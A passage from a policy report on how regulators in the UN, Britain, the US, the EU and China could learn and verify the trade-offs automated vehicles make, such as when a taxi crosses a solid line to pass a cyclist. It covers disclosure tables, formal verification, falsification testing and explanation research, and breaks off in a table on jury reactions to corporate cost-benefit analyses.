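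This gives an authority its best chance to learn a maker's ranking. It could ask what the maker's competent and careful driver would do behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h, and for how long. The answer would reveal part of the ranking. But guidance is weaker than a requirement, and the forum won't vote on the guidance document until March 2027 at the earliest. Consumer Reports also objects that comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria, because neither the maker nor NHTSA could tell whether a car had met the standard.

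Checking compliance may be harder than drafting the requirements. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, found that Regulation No. 185 contains some requirements with no provision for assessing them and some assessments that match no requirement. Another British paper, on approving a driving system separately from the car, lists the withholding of information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If a supplier sets the weights and a carmaker installs the system, the carmaker may not know how heavily the system penalises crossing a line.

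Japan has asked the drafting group to consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to deciding what to do. Japan warns in its paper that these systems offer limited insight into their decisions, that engineers may struggle to reproduce what happened, and that investigators may not find the root cause of a crash. The group has listed end-to-end AI as future work, along with changes to software parameters and thresholds for system updates. Its deadline for proposals is January 2029.

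The group has also postponed the trade-off over where a car stops when it can't continue. A July proposal for the guidance removed text on the subject and left for later the cases in which the stopping place contributes to a collision. Someone has already been hurt in connection with this trade-off, as Cruise's taxi caused its worst harm while moving somewhere it would be less in the way.

### What the recorder keeps

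The UN rules call the recorder a data storage system for automated driving. According to guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, people must be able to retrieve its data through an interface based on a public standard. The car's display must also show when the driving system was switched on and off. That helps a driver who needs to prove the car was driving, but it adds little in a taxi that always drives itself.

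A recorder that saves data around safety-related events will also miss many trade-offs. If the taxi squeezes past the cyclist and nobody is hurt, the recorder may not trigger. Even if it saves the speed and the gap, an investigator would need the scores of the rejected manoeuvres to learn why the taxi didn't wait.

A maker could reasonably object to keeping all the camera footage, because it would take a lot of storage, computing power and bandwidth, and would collect data about people who happen to be nearby. These concerns hardly apply to the planner's scores, which take little space and show no one's face. Suppose the taxi scores ten manoeuvres ten times a second and stores ten four-byte numbers for each. That comes to 4 kB a second, or about 14 MB an hour, which is less than a minute of ordinary compressed video. The taxi could store even less by keeping only the scores from moments when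 it changed its plan or broke a rule.

A learned policy may have no such scores. Investigators would then need the sensor data to replay the decision, and that data takes up far more space and shows people's faces. So the objection is strongest for the systems whose decisions are hardest to explain, and a regulator may have to accept short clips from selected moments.

### Great Britain's ten principles

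Great Britain has written down more of what a driverless car should respect. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary can authorise a car only if it can drive itself safely and legally. When judging its safety, the secretary must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of that statement on 17 June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that closed on 9 September. The draft has no legal force until the government finalises the text and puts it before Parliament.

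Its ten principles are that self-driving vehicles should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for all
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive themselves only within their design limits
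10. suit the territory where they operate

The draft numbers these principles but doesn't rank them. The law helps decide what the taxi should do. Squeezing past at 0.8 m is hard to reconcile with the seventh principle, and the Highway Code advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m. Crossing the line is probably lawful, because Britain makes an exception for passing cyclists travelling at 10 mph or less. If the cyclist speeds up to 18 km/h, or about 11 mph, the first principle counts against crossing, and none of the other nine clearly overrides it.

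Delay isn't in any of the ten principles. A planner that crosses the line mainly to save time therefore relies on a value outside them, and the draft wouldn't require the planner's maker to mention this.

The sixth principle, on who bears the risk, includes avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users", which would rule out making passengers safer by putting cyclists at greater risk. To apply it, an authority would need separate risk figures for each group and some idea of what counts as "disproportionate", which the draft doesn't define.

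The department left out explainability and cyber resilience because it considers both best dealt with elsewhere. It refers readers to another document for its cyber security plans but doesn't say where explainability will be covered. Respondents to an earlier call for evidence had also suggested "transparent and risk-based decision taking" as a behaviour specific to automated vehicles. The department wrote principles for two other attributes of that kind, operating limits and local conditions, but not for this one.

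The omission is defensible, because the principles exist to help decide whether a car can drive safely and legally, and a car could do that without explaining itself. The Act also gives the government separate powers to demand data, but these are of limited use to an official who doesn't know that a trade-off exists.

The Department for Transport received 80 responses to the call for evidence, none from academic or disability organisations. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the department's summary of these responses, reports that most of those who answered the question about evidence before deployment wanted a safety case and test results. Some respondents criticised the approach for relying too much on makers' own safety cases, and contrasted it with how governments license drivers and regulate medicines.

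Many respondents raised concerns about incident reporting. Some wanted compulsory reporting of near misses, and several wanted it for all incidents, partly because companies might otherwise leave out minor ones. Near-miss reports would help regulators assess trade-offs, because a setting that favours speed will produce many close passes before it produces an injury. Some respondents also wanted the government to define a near miss. If the definition required somebody to brake or swerve, a steady pass at 0.8 m wouldn't count.

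### The United States, the European Union and China

The main federal reporting rule in the United States is NHTSA's 2021 Standing General Order, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver-assistance systems. Consumer Reports wants companies to also state whether the system had failed, left its operating limits or received remote help, and how many miles the fleet had driven. These additions would make crash figures much more useful, but the figures would still omit cases where a taxi crosses a solid line without hitting anyone.

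Consumer Reports warns that a safety case could become a documentation exercise if nobody reviews it independently. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and on compliance with the laws of different places.

California comes closer to regulating the trade-off itself. Since 2018, its rules for deploying driverless cars have required makers to certify that a car is designed to obey traffic law except where breaking it is necessary to make people safer. In effect, this is a priority order that puts safety above the law and doesn't accept saving time as a reason to break it. With the weights used here, the taxi would fail this requirement, because it crosses the line to avoid delay even though following is safer. Since July 2026, California's police have also been able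 to send the maker a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, though the notice records only the breach and not the reason for it.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), amended in March 2026, sets the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. Under the 2022 version, if a risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or give lives outside the vehicle lower priority than those inside. These limits are clear and sensible, but they concern the rare crash in which someone must come to harm, and don't settle how much risk the vehicle may impose on a cyclist to shorten a passenger's trip by a minute.

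The European Transport Safety Council objected to a provision in draft approval rules that let manufacturers define the criteria for acceptable safety, subject to an authority's approval. It argued that regulators should set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers should demonstrate that they meet it. A manufacturer that proposes its own criteria strongly influences the trade-off, even if an official approves them.

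The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for vehicles to the vehicle approval rules, although the Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk systems into account when it revises those rules. Data protection law gives people access to personal data about themselves, so a cyclist filmed by the taxi's cameras might be able to obtain the footage. It also gives people a right to meaningful information about some fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but a court would have to interpret that right very broadly to cover an ordinary overtake.

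China has a mandatory national standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's delegate told the UN working party in January 2026 that the national rule built on the draft global regulation and added more detailed provisions.

### What the ethics commissions asked for

Two official bodies had asked for more openness than these rules provide. In 2017, the German transport ministry's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules. The commission put human life above property and animals, and it rejected any distinction between potential victims by age, sex or other personal features. It also wanted the principles for programming the cars to be as transparent as possible, communicated to the public and reviewed by a suitable independent body.

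In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, with 20 recommendations. It called for more transparent algorithmic decisions, audits of the algorithms, and measures to reduce the unequal danger that road users face. It also recommended that authorities investigate when a driverless car should be allowed to break a traffic rule, which is the question raised by the taxi behind the cyclist.

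European law has adopted part of this. The 2022 approval rules include the ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, and the British draft has a principle on fairness between groups. The German commission's request for public, independently reviewed programming principles has had much less effect. This may be because makers can easily accept a ban on choosing victims by age, whereas publishing how long a car waits behind a cyclist exposes them to objections from everyone who would have chosen a different number.

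Neither commission offered such a number, so a maker that accepted all 40 rules and recommendations would still have to choose its own number for weighing a small risk against a short delay.

### Results, behaviour or stated priorities

Some people would say that regulators don't need to know a maker's priorities as long as its cars drive well. The Department for Transport has chosen to judge cars by their behaviour, and people at its public workshops tended to describe careful and competent driving that way too. Some people care even more about results. The department cites research by Waymo, covering 56.7 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured cyclists than human drivers did. A cyclist may reasonably care more about that figure than about how heavily a maker weights delay.

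Judging vehicles by their results and behaviour has other advantages. It accounts for perception errors, which a list of priorities does not. It also works for learned policies that have no explicit trade-off weights to publish. And it is harder to satisfy with empty statements, since any company can write "safety first" in a document.

But results arrive late. The department rejected a numerical safety target partly because small early fleets wouldn't produce enough data, and because nobody can know a car's collision record when authorising it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet drives a million miles a week and one cyclist is seriously injured every 10 million miles, or about five a year. If a software update doubled the risk, the expected number would rise to about ten a year. But even if the risk hadn't changed, ten or more injuries would occur by chance in about 4% of years,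 so the authority would wait a year for fairly weak evidence.

Near misses provide faster evidence, if the measures suit the trade-off. European Commission research, presented to the UN group and summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested two risk measures on a set of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, distance headway (the gap to the vehicle in front) scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time-to-collision scored 0.832. Both help detect a car that follows too closely, but they aren't designed to measure the sideways gap when a car passes a cyclist, so a fleet could do well on both and still pass cyclists at 0.8 m.

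Behavioural tests avoid the wait, but the authority has to choose the right scenes. With the weights used earlier, crossing carries a penalty of 39 points, and following carries 5 points plus one for each second of delay. The taxi therefore crosses once the delay would exceed 34 seconds. Following at 15 km/h instead of driving at 45 km/h adds 0.16 seconds per metre, so the taxi crosses when the solid line continues for more than about 210 m. An authority that tested it on lines of 100 m and 200 m would see it follow both times, and could conclude that it never crosses.

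This is the best practical reason to require stated priorities. If the maker discloses the 210 m threshold, the authority knows to test on either side of it and can check whether the statement is true. A statement also identifies who chose the threshold, which observed driving cannot do. Requiring both a statement and driving tests would be better than relying on either alone, and the statement takes less work for any maker that already knows its own settings.

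### A disclosure for the cyclist

A useful disclosure would describe a recurring situation rather than the software as a whole. Tesla's recall filing on the rolling stop is the nearest real example. The table below is a similar disclosure for the taxi, with added items that are needed in light of the technical methods and the incidents. All the entries are invented, but the thresholds follow from the weights and risks used throughout this report.

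| Item | Entry for the taxi |
|---|---|
| Situation | Cyclist at 15 km/h on a 45 km/h road, one lane each way, solid line |
| Weights | 1 point per second of delay, 5 per unit of risk, 20 per line crossing, with the formula for risk attached |
| Effect | Crosses if the line continues for more than about 210 m |
| Thresholds | On a 400 m line, crosses only if the estimated risk is below 9 units. No fixed minimum gap |
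| Who bears the risk | Following: cyclist 1 unit. Crossing: cyclist 1, passenger 1, oncoming traffic 1 |
| Approved by | The company's safety director, on a stated date. No outside review |
| Evidence | 10,000 simulated encounters and 200 on a test track, with the number of crossings and the smallest gap |
| Known exceptions | If oncoming traffic prevents crossing and the line continues for more than about 590 m, squeezes past at 0.8 m |
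| Last change | An update cut the line penalty from 60 points to 20. Before that, the taxi crossed only if the line continued for more than about 460 m |

The entry for exceptions should alarm a regulator. When the taxi can't cross the solid line, it compares following the cyclist with squeezing past at 0.8 m, which carries a penalty of 100 points. The penalty for following exceeds that once the delay is longer than 95 seconds, or about 590 m of solid line. The taxi can therefore end up squeezing past cyclists on long roads with heavy traffic without any engineer having intended it, because the penalties are added up with no minimum gap. Working out the entry would probably lead the maker to set a minimum before any official read it.

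The row on who bears the risk is just as informative. In these figures, crossing is no riskier for the cyclist than following. The extra risk falls on the passenger and on people in oncoming cars, who gain nothing from it. Disclosing only the total risk would hide this.

For the public, the maker could summarize the table in one sentence: "On roads like this, our taxis cross a solid line to pass a slow cyclist if waiting would take more than about half a minute." The maker should also publish the exception, since it affects cyclists.

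A maker with a learned policy would have to report its reward terms and data sources instead of the weights, and find the thresholds by running the policy on simulated roads with solid lines of different lengths. It would probably find a range instead of a single point. The taxi might cross the line on 10% of roads where it is 150 m long and on 90% of roads where it is 300 m long. An authority could still use that range to choose its tests.

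The last row is the easiest to neglect. One changed number more than halved the length of solid line at which the taxi crosses, and an update can deliver such a change to a whole fleet overnight. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities regulate AI in vehicles through a company's procedures, including its control of changes, so that they needn't repeat approval for every model update. That would save much work, but it would make the maker's own record of changes much more important. It would be better for the maker to run the same set of scenes after each update and report any threshold for the vehicle's behaviour that has moved by more than an agreed amount, because filing a new disclosure for every update would give officials too much to read.

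## How do explanations relate to verification by developers?

Suppose the taxi's maker claims that its cars put safety before saving time. A version precise enough to check is that the taxi never takes more than 5 units of risk when a manoeuvre within that limit is available. Call this rule P. An authority might want to know whether the taxis always follow P, whether one taxi followed it on the day somebody complained, and whether P is a good rule. Developers need different evidence to answer each question.

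| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The taxi always follows P | Verification, by proof or by tests across the situations it may meet | A single situation in which it breaks P |
| This decision followed P | A log of the available manoeuvres and their estimated risks | A rejected manoeuvre within the limit, when the chosen one exceeded it |
| P is acceptable | A justification based on ethics, law and public debate | A better argument, but no test of the car |

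*Explainability*, Omeiza and Kunze's guidance for the car industry, describes accountability as the ability to determine whether a decision complied with the relevant standards and to hold someone responsible if it did not. An explanation of one decision can help with both, but it is weak evidence of how the car behaves in other situations.

With the weights used earlier, the taxi crosses a clear 400 m solid line at 3 units of risk. It is true to say that it did not squeeze past because the 17 extra units of risk outweighed the benefit of saving 4 seconds and not crossing the line. The log is also consistent with P. But on a 600 m line with steady oncoming traffic, the exception in its disclosure applies. Following scores 101 penalty points and squeezing past scores 100, so the taxi squeezes past at 20 units of risk when it could have followed at 1. This breaks P, even though the explanation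 of the first decision is still true.

This planner only adds up penalties, so P did not affect either decision. On the 400 m line, the taxi complied by coincidence. A developer who checks only whether the logged choice fits the rule will miss this.

### Proving that software follows its ranking

The strongest evidence that a system always follows a priority is a proof. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) gives one for an agent that controls an unmanned aircraft. The agent is a program with explicit beliefs, goals and plans, and it has a ranked list of things to avoid, such as harming people or damaging property. The paper proves that the agent chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs".

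An earlier conference paper by the same researchers, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes how this works. When the agent's normal plans run out or fail, it requests new ones from a separate planner. Each new plan is labelled with the items it might violate. The agent compares the most serious violation in each plan, works down the ranking if they tie, and picks the least bad plan.

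In one scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but that fails to avoid the intruder. The planner then offers three plans:

- turning left, which breaks the right-turn rule
- an emergency landing, which risks breaking a low-flying rule, hitting objects on the ground and hitting an aircraft
- returning to base, which risks hitting an aircraft

The researchers used model checking, a technique that explores every possible run of a program within a model of its surroundings. Here the intruder could appear or disappear at any point, and any plan could succeed or fail. For each item φ on the list, they checked a property of this form:

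always( the agent believes its chosen plan risks φ → it believes every untried plan risks φ or something at least as serious )

The paper gives four such properties. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

A verification result depends on the exact wording of the properties. Once turning left has failed, the agent should return to base, because that risks one violation while the emergency landing risks three. But the four properties would also hold for an agent that chose the emergency landing, since both plans risk the most serious violation, hitting an aircraft. Dennis and colleagues note that further properties of the same kind can establish that the agent always takes the most ethical option. Readers told that a maker has "verified its priorities" should therefore ask to see the properties.

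The same technique would suit a taxi with the priority order "risk limit, law, time". One property would be:

always( the chosen manoeuvre breaks the law → every other available manoeuvre breaks the law or exceeds the risk limit )

Each manoeuvre is either within the risk limit or not, and either legal or not, so it has one of four possible labels. Three manoeuvres have 4³ = 64 combinations of labels, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a similar check on a robot that had to keep people away from danger. That check covered every combination of labels for two or three possible tasks.

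The check is so small because it uses labels in place of the road, which means the proof depends on those labels. If the taxi's software wrongly labels the squeeze as 4 units of risk, the squeeze counts as safe, legal and quick. The taxi then takes it, and the proof still holds. Fisher explained in slides from 2015 that this kind of verification covers what a system tries to do and why, not what it does.

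Another assumption is that the planner makes suitable manoeuvres available. If it never proposes following the cyclist, the taxi can squeeze past and still have chosen the best available manoeuvre. In the aircraft study, the researchers wrote the planner's answers by hand for each scenario. They also assumed that the designers knew every context in advance and that the aircraft was in only one context at a time. They left open how well the method would scale.

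For cyclists, the most important assumption in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) is that the system's reasoning in normal circumstances is ethical by default because testing or verification has already covered it. The system applies its ethical ranking only in exceptional circumstances. Encountering a slow cyclist is a normal circumstance, so a maker that copied this design would still need separate evidence for the trade-off its cars make most often.

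*Formal Raising* (2026) summarises a later study by Ghosh and Smith that handles changing surroundings and several agents at once, again using a drone as the case study.

Verification can also produce statements that people can read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that the model checker for this family of agents works on the code that will run in operation, and that developers could translate the properties it checks into ordinary language. A regulator could then check whether a property such as "the taxi breaks the law only if every alternative is illegal or too risky" matches what the maker promised.

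### When the specification is wrong

A proof compares a system with its specification, so it can't reveal that the specification is a mistake. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* happens to contain an example. In another scenario, an unmanned aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. The text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as the worst outcome and damaging the unmanned one as the least bad, but the program listing reverses these ranks. Under the paper's convention, an agent with the reversed ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft.

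This is probably an error in the printed listing, because the agent reportedly turned left. But if developers generated their properties from the stored ranks, the agent would pass with either version. They would catch the error only if someone had used the intended ranking to write the properties separately. The same applies when a taxi's maker checks the planner against the planner's own settings file.

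People can also approve each part of a specification and miss what the parts do together. Dennis and Fisher report an example from their own work on a smart home, in which a fire breaks out while it is dark. The software can turn on the lights and start an evacuation. The designers gave a value of −1 to having the lights on, because that uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. They used the principle of double effect, under which a bad consequence must not be the means to a good one. People could leave only if they could see, so the lights were a means to the evacuation, and the software ruled out the evacuation.

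Each of these choices looks harmless on its own. A taxi that applied the same principle and assigned a negative value to crossing a line could never cross one to give a cyclist room. The system's designers could not agree on a satisfactory fix, though Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a side effect of the lights being on.

They also recommend checking behaviour in specific scenarios, such as whether the house always evacuates people in a fire, day or night. For an aircraft making an emergency landing, they checked that it would use a public road only if no empty field was available. A taxi maker could similarly check that its car never passes a cyclist at a distance of 0.8 m when it could wait. These checks can show whether the ranking produces the behaviour people wanted, but not whether they were right to want it.

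### Searching for violations

Most planners are too complicated for an exhaustive proof, so developers search in simulation for situations in which the planners fail. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) combines this search with ranked rules. It defines 19 driving rules, each with a score for how severe a violation is, and sorts them into groups such as safety, road compliance and comfort. The search varies details such as speeds and distances, and uses the result of each run to choose the next. This method builds on *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021).

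A run's total is the sum of the weights of the rules it broke. A rule's weight is 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. If the taxi's three rules are ranked in a single order, the risk limit has a weight of 4, the law 2 and the limit on delay 1. Breaking the risk limit therefore counts for more than breaking both of the others.

Chang and colleagues tested two simulated drivers, a learned policy and a simple rule-based planner that followed a given path. They used 200 common scenarios and 27 based on Californian collision reports, with 30 runs of each. The drivers broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of runs, depending on the driver and the type of scenario.

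Developers can learn little about priorities from that range, because a car can break a rule while following its priorities. A taxi that loses 64 seconds behind the cyclist breaks the limit on delay, but it should do so under the ranking "risk limit, law, time". To find a broken priority, the search must also check whether the car had an option that the ranking prefers, as the aircraft properties do.

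Chang and colleagues also compared their ranking with people's preferences between pairs of recorded paths. The ranking agreed with people about 81% of the time, close to the rate of about 84% at which a typical individual agreed with the majority. They then changed how one set of rules decided whether a vehicle was in front of the car or to its side. This changed the preferred path in only 23 cases, but it changed the deciding rule in 251. Changing a definition can therefore change an explanation that names the deciding rule, even when the preferred path stays the same.

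Whether verification finds a violation depends on the rules as well as the search. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules for checking a planner, but two of them, one on turn signals and one on lane selection, are advisory and can never register a violation. Passing all 25 therefore doesn't show whether a planner follows those two.

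The search can also miss failures. In *ROMAN* (2026), a new search tool found on average 56% more traffic-law violations than an older one, LawBreaker, and produced violations of some laws that neither of the two older tools had triggered. A developer who had used only the older tools might have concluded that the software obeyed those laws. *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge* (2021) states that finding no failing scenario does not guarantee that none exists.

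For the taxi, a search would have to vary the length of the solid line and the oncoming traffic together. If it varied only the length, it would find the length at which the taxi starts to cross but miss the close pass on long, busy roads.

### Monitors on the road

A run-time monitor checks the car while it drives. According to the survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), many planning systems now test each planned path against formal rules and, if it breaks one, reject it or activate a safety supervisor. Rizaldi and colleagues proved that their rule checker's logic was correct.

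In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a monitor in the cars' boots to test 20 automated systems from research institutions at a Chinese driving competition. The cars drove on real roads, with simulated traffic added to what they perceived. The monitor found that 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, for example over double solid lines, and more than half failed to give way properly. Experts confirmed its findings. The researchers designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations, so these are not rates for everyday driving.

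A language model derived the monitor's requirements from Chinese traffic law, which saves experts from writing every rule by hand. On a separate set of scenarios, its wording scored 0.73 for overlap with the experts' version on things a car must do and 0.77 on things it must not do, where 1 is a perfect match. That was about twice as good as the alternatives, but a monitor built this way could still miss a rule or apply the wrong one.

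A monitor for traffic law would flag the taxi every time it crossed the line, whether for the cyclist's sake or to save time. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) therefore adds a "validator", a second program that decides whether the circumstances excuse each possible violation the monitor records. The validator would excuse an ambulance for running a red light, but not an ordinary car.

To judge whether a taxi followed its priorities when it crossed a line, a validator would need to know the risk and legality of the manoeuvres the taxi rejected, not just the type of vehicle. With that information, the check is simple, and the car could run it after every decision and report any breach of P without waiting for a complaint. But if the check uses the planner's own risk estimates, it will repeat the planner's errors, so the car should estimate at least the gap to the cyclist separately from the planner.

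### Scoring a path for several people

Suryana and colleagues propose a different check on individual decisions. Their trajectory evaluation framework, which found that a small-gap overtake scored best with equal weights, doesn't test for a broken rule. It measures how well each candidate path T suits the people it affects:

S(T) = B(w) × Σᵢ wᵢ Σ_b α_ib F_ib(T)

Here wᵢ is the weight of person *i*, and α_ib is the weight that this person gives to reason *b*. F_ib(T) is a score from 0 to 1 for how well the path satisfies that reason, averaged over the whole path. In the overtaking test, the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist had one reason each. The system looked for new paths when the car's score fell below 0.7 while it was behind the cyclist.

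Giving more weight to the policymaker made following the cyclist score highest, while giving more weight to the cyclist favoured the overtake with the largest gap. Small changes in the weights could abruptly change which option scored highest, so a developer could use the scores to see how close a decision was to changing.

Averaging scores over the path makes the framework less suitable for catching brief dangers. With the published constant, being a metre on the wrong side lowers the policymaker's score to 0.82 at that moment. If this lasts 2 seconds on a 20-second path, the average is still 0.98. The average also understates the danger of a very close pass that lasts a second, so a developer should also record the lowest score on the path.

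B(w) is a balance function that lowers the score when the weights w are far from an ideal set w\*, normally equal weights for all *n* people:

B(w) = (1 − √(Σ(wᵢ − wᵢ\*)² / n) / √(Σ(wᵢ\*)²)) × the smallest value of wᵢ/wᵢ\*

The factor meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone depends only on the weights, so it multiplies every path's score by the same amount. It can't change which path is chosen, except that all paths tie at zero if someone's weight is zero. It is better understood as a warning about the weights than as protection for the cyclist.

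For weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the paper reports a balance of 0.487, but the function's printed formula gives about 0.40. Leaving out the second square root gives 0.487, so the software probably used a slightly different formula. The difference doesn't affect which path ranks first, but an authority that relied on the written description to verify the software would be checking a different system.

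Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the framework doesn't determine the right weights, and that it treats legality as a matter of degree, although a police officer might not. So far they have tested it on one car and one cyclist.

### Explanations for finding faults

A true explanation can reveal a fault that the developers never thought to test for. For example, the explanation "Passed at 0.8 m because waiting would have cost 101 points" is faithful, and any engineer who reads it will see that something is wrong. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) makes the same point about a car that drives through a red light. If the explanation correctly identifies the mistake, engineers can trace the problem in the car's perception, but they have little information to work with if the explanation is wrong too.

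*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats explaining how and why a failure happened, locating the faulty part, and repairing it as separate tasks. In the close pass, for example, the explanation points to the delay penalty, but the fault is arguably the missing minimum gap. Lowering the weight on delay would only move the problem to longer roads.

Explanations are especially useful when the car does the right thing for the wrong reason, because it will still pass a test of its behaviour. The clearest case in the research is the lunar lander that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined, where rewards meant only to speed up training were guiding the lander near the ground. *D'BEAST* (2026) describes a way to look for such cases in a learned driving agent. To explain why the agent chose one action over another, the method searches for the smallest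 group of recorded bad experiences, such as collisions in training, whose removal would change the choice. If a taxi avoided squeezing past cyclists only because of a few crashes on one simulated bend, its developers would have a good reason to test it elsewhere.

There is encouraging but limited evidence that people can use explanations to fix faults. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), users questioned a game-playing agent about its actions and corrected it through the same system. They took 24.67 minutes on average to fix three bugs, and only one user failed to fix one of them. When the researchers tried to fix the bugs by adjusting the rewards instead, two of the retrained agents still had all three and the others still had one. But the users could edit the agent's behaviour as well as read explanations, so much of their success may have come from the editing.

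Other studies found no such benefit. In *ACTER* (2024), explanations of how different earlier actions would have avoided a failure did not help non-experts diagnose or correct it. The researchers did not test experts, who might have done better. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), explanations improved people's understanding of what agents were trying to do but did not help them choose the right agent for a task. Participants were also dissatisfied with the explanations that had helped them, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the improvement.

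Together, these results suggest that understanding an agent better is not enough to find its faults, and that researchers should measure fault-finding directly. *ASQ-IT* (2023) does this well. The researchers built faulty driving agents by joining two policies, so that a car drove normally until a trigger, such as being in a certain lane near another car, switched it to a policy designed to cause collisions. Participants then had to identify the fault using either their own queries or a fixed video summary. Because the researchers had planted the fault, they knew the correct answer. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) goes further and uses repair as the measure of success.

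In a version for the taxi, researchers would plant the 600 m close pass in a planner that otherwise behaves well, and give one group of engineers contrastive explanations and another only the driving logs. They would then compare how many engineers in each group found the fault and how long they took.

### Drivers with no written priorities

Developers can't model-check the ranking in a large learned model because it has none that they can read, and the model's stated reasons often don't match its path. Jian and colleagues argue that autonomous cars break traffic laws mainly because most driving models learn from data and their training doesn't explicitly encode the law. Dennis and Fisher concede that formally verifying ethics learned entirely from data may not currently be possible, and recommend testing such systems for the same properties instead.

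Violation search works on these models because it needs only their behaviour. In the ScenicRules tests, the learned policy broke at least one rule in 97% of runs in common scenarios without pedestrians or cyclists, compared with 77% for the rule-based planner. In the corresponding near-accident scenarios, both broke rules almost every time, but the learned policy's average severity score was about half as high (0.25 compared with 0.47, where 1 means breaking every rule). A developer who only counted violations would miss that difference. Neither system resembles the one driving a commercial taxi, so the comparison illustrates what the method can reveal but doesn't establish which kind of system is safer.

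Developers can also apply written rules from outside the model. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to maps covering more than 1,500 km of road in nine areas of the United States and China where driverless taxis operate, so that a planner can look up what the law requires at each point. Their monitor works with any driver because it checks only the movements of the car and the surrounding traffic.

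A more ambitious design would follow the aircraft study. The learned model would propose several paths, other software would label their risks and legal breaches, and a small program with an explicit ranking would choose one. Developers could verify that program completely. The proof would not cover errors in the labels or cases where the model proposes only bad paths, but testers could concentrate on those. The program would also give the maker accurate contrastive explanations of its choice, although these would not reveal why the model proposed those paths.

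### Proof without explanation, and explanation without proof

If developers have proved that the taxi follows P whenever its labels are correct, an explanation of one decision adds no evidence for that. Explanations are still useful after a close pass, when an investigator needs to know whether a label was wrong, a manoeuvre was missing from the list, or the property didn't cover the situation. The investigator can't distinguish these cases using the proof, which holds in all three, but can do so using the record of that decision. People who object to P itself also need to know what it led the car to do.

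Faithful explanations are a weak substitute for verification, although using them that way is attractive for learned models that nobody can verify. Suppose a maker produces accurate explanations for 10,000 randomly chosen encounters with cyclists, and every decision followed P. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate of violations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. A fleet that met 20,000 cyclists a day could break P six times daily. Explanations given only when passengers ask would be even weaker evidence, because passengers rarely question a manoeuvre that saves them time.

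A single faithful explanation can nevertheless disprove the claim that a taxi always follows P, even though thousands could not prove it. It would do so if it showed that the taxi accepted 20 units of risk to avoid a delay when it could have followed at a risk of 1. Developers can also use the explanation to guide their next tests. They can turn the incident into a property, search other road lengths and traffic levels for the same fault, add a minimum gap, and run the search again. The repaired taxi might then follow a cyclist for 2 km on a busy road, which takes eight minutes at 15 km/h instead of less than three at 45 km/h. This complies with P, but further testing can't determine whether the people waiting behind should have to accept the delay.

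## Why might companies avoid stating their trade-offs?

Once the taxi's maker has found that its cars pass cyclists closely on long, busy roads, it could write down how they weigh saving a passenger a minute against the risk to a cyclist. A regulator could use that document to choose its tests, but a lawyer could also read it to a jury after a collision. Makers have reason to worry about lawsuits, public anger, lost customers, rivals and road users who take advantage, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these worries than for others.

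### What jurors do with a cost-benefit analysis

In 1999, a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages, on top of compensation, over a crash in which a drunk driver hit a Chevrolet Malibu from behind and six people were severely burned. An internal memo had valued the deaths from such fires at $2.20 per new car, while moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car, according to the plaintiffs. "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them," one juror told reporters. A judge later cut the award to about $1.1 billion.

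The economist W. Kip Viscusi tested whether jurors punish companies simply for weighing costs against lives. For *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave 489 jury-eligible Americans different versions of a case about a car company. In the versions below, the company could have prevented ten expected deaths by redesigning an electrical system for $400 a car, or $40 million in total, but had not. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and the company had since changed the design. The last two rows come from a sequel with 206 people, *Punitive Damages* (2002). *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports the results of both studies.

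| What the company had done | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
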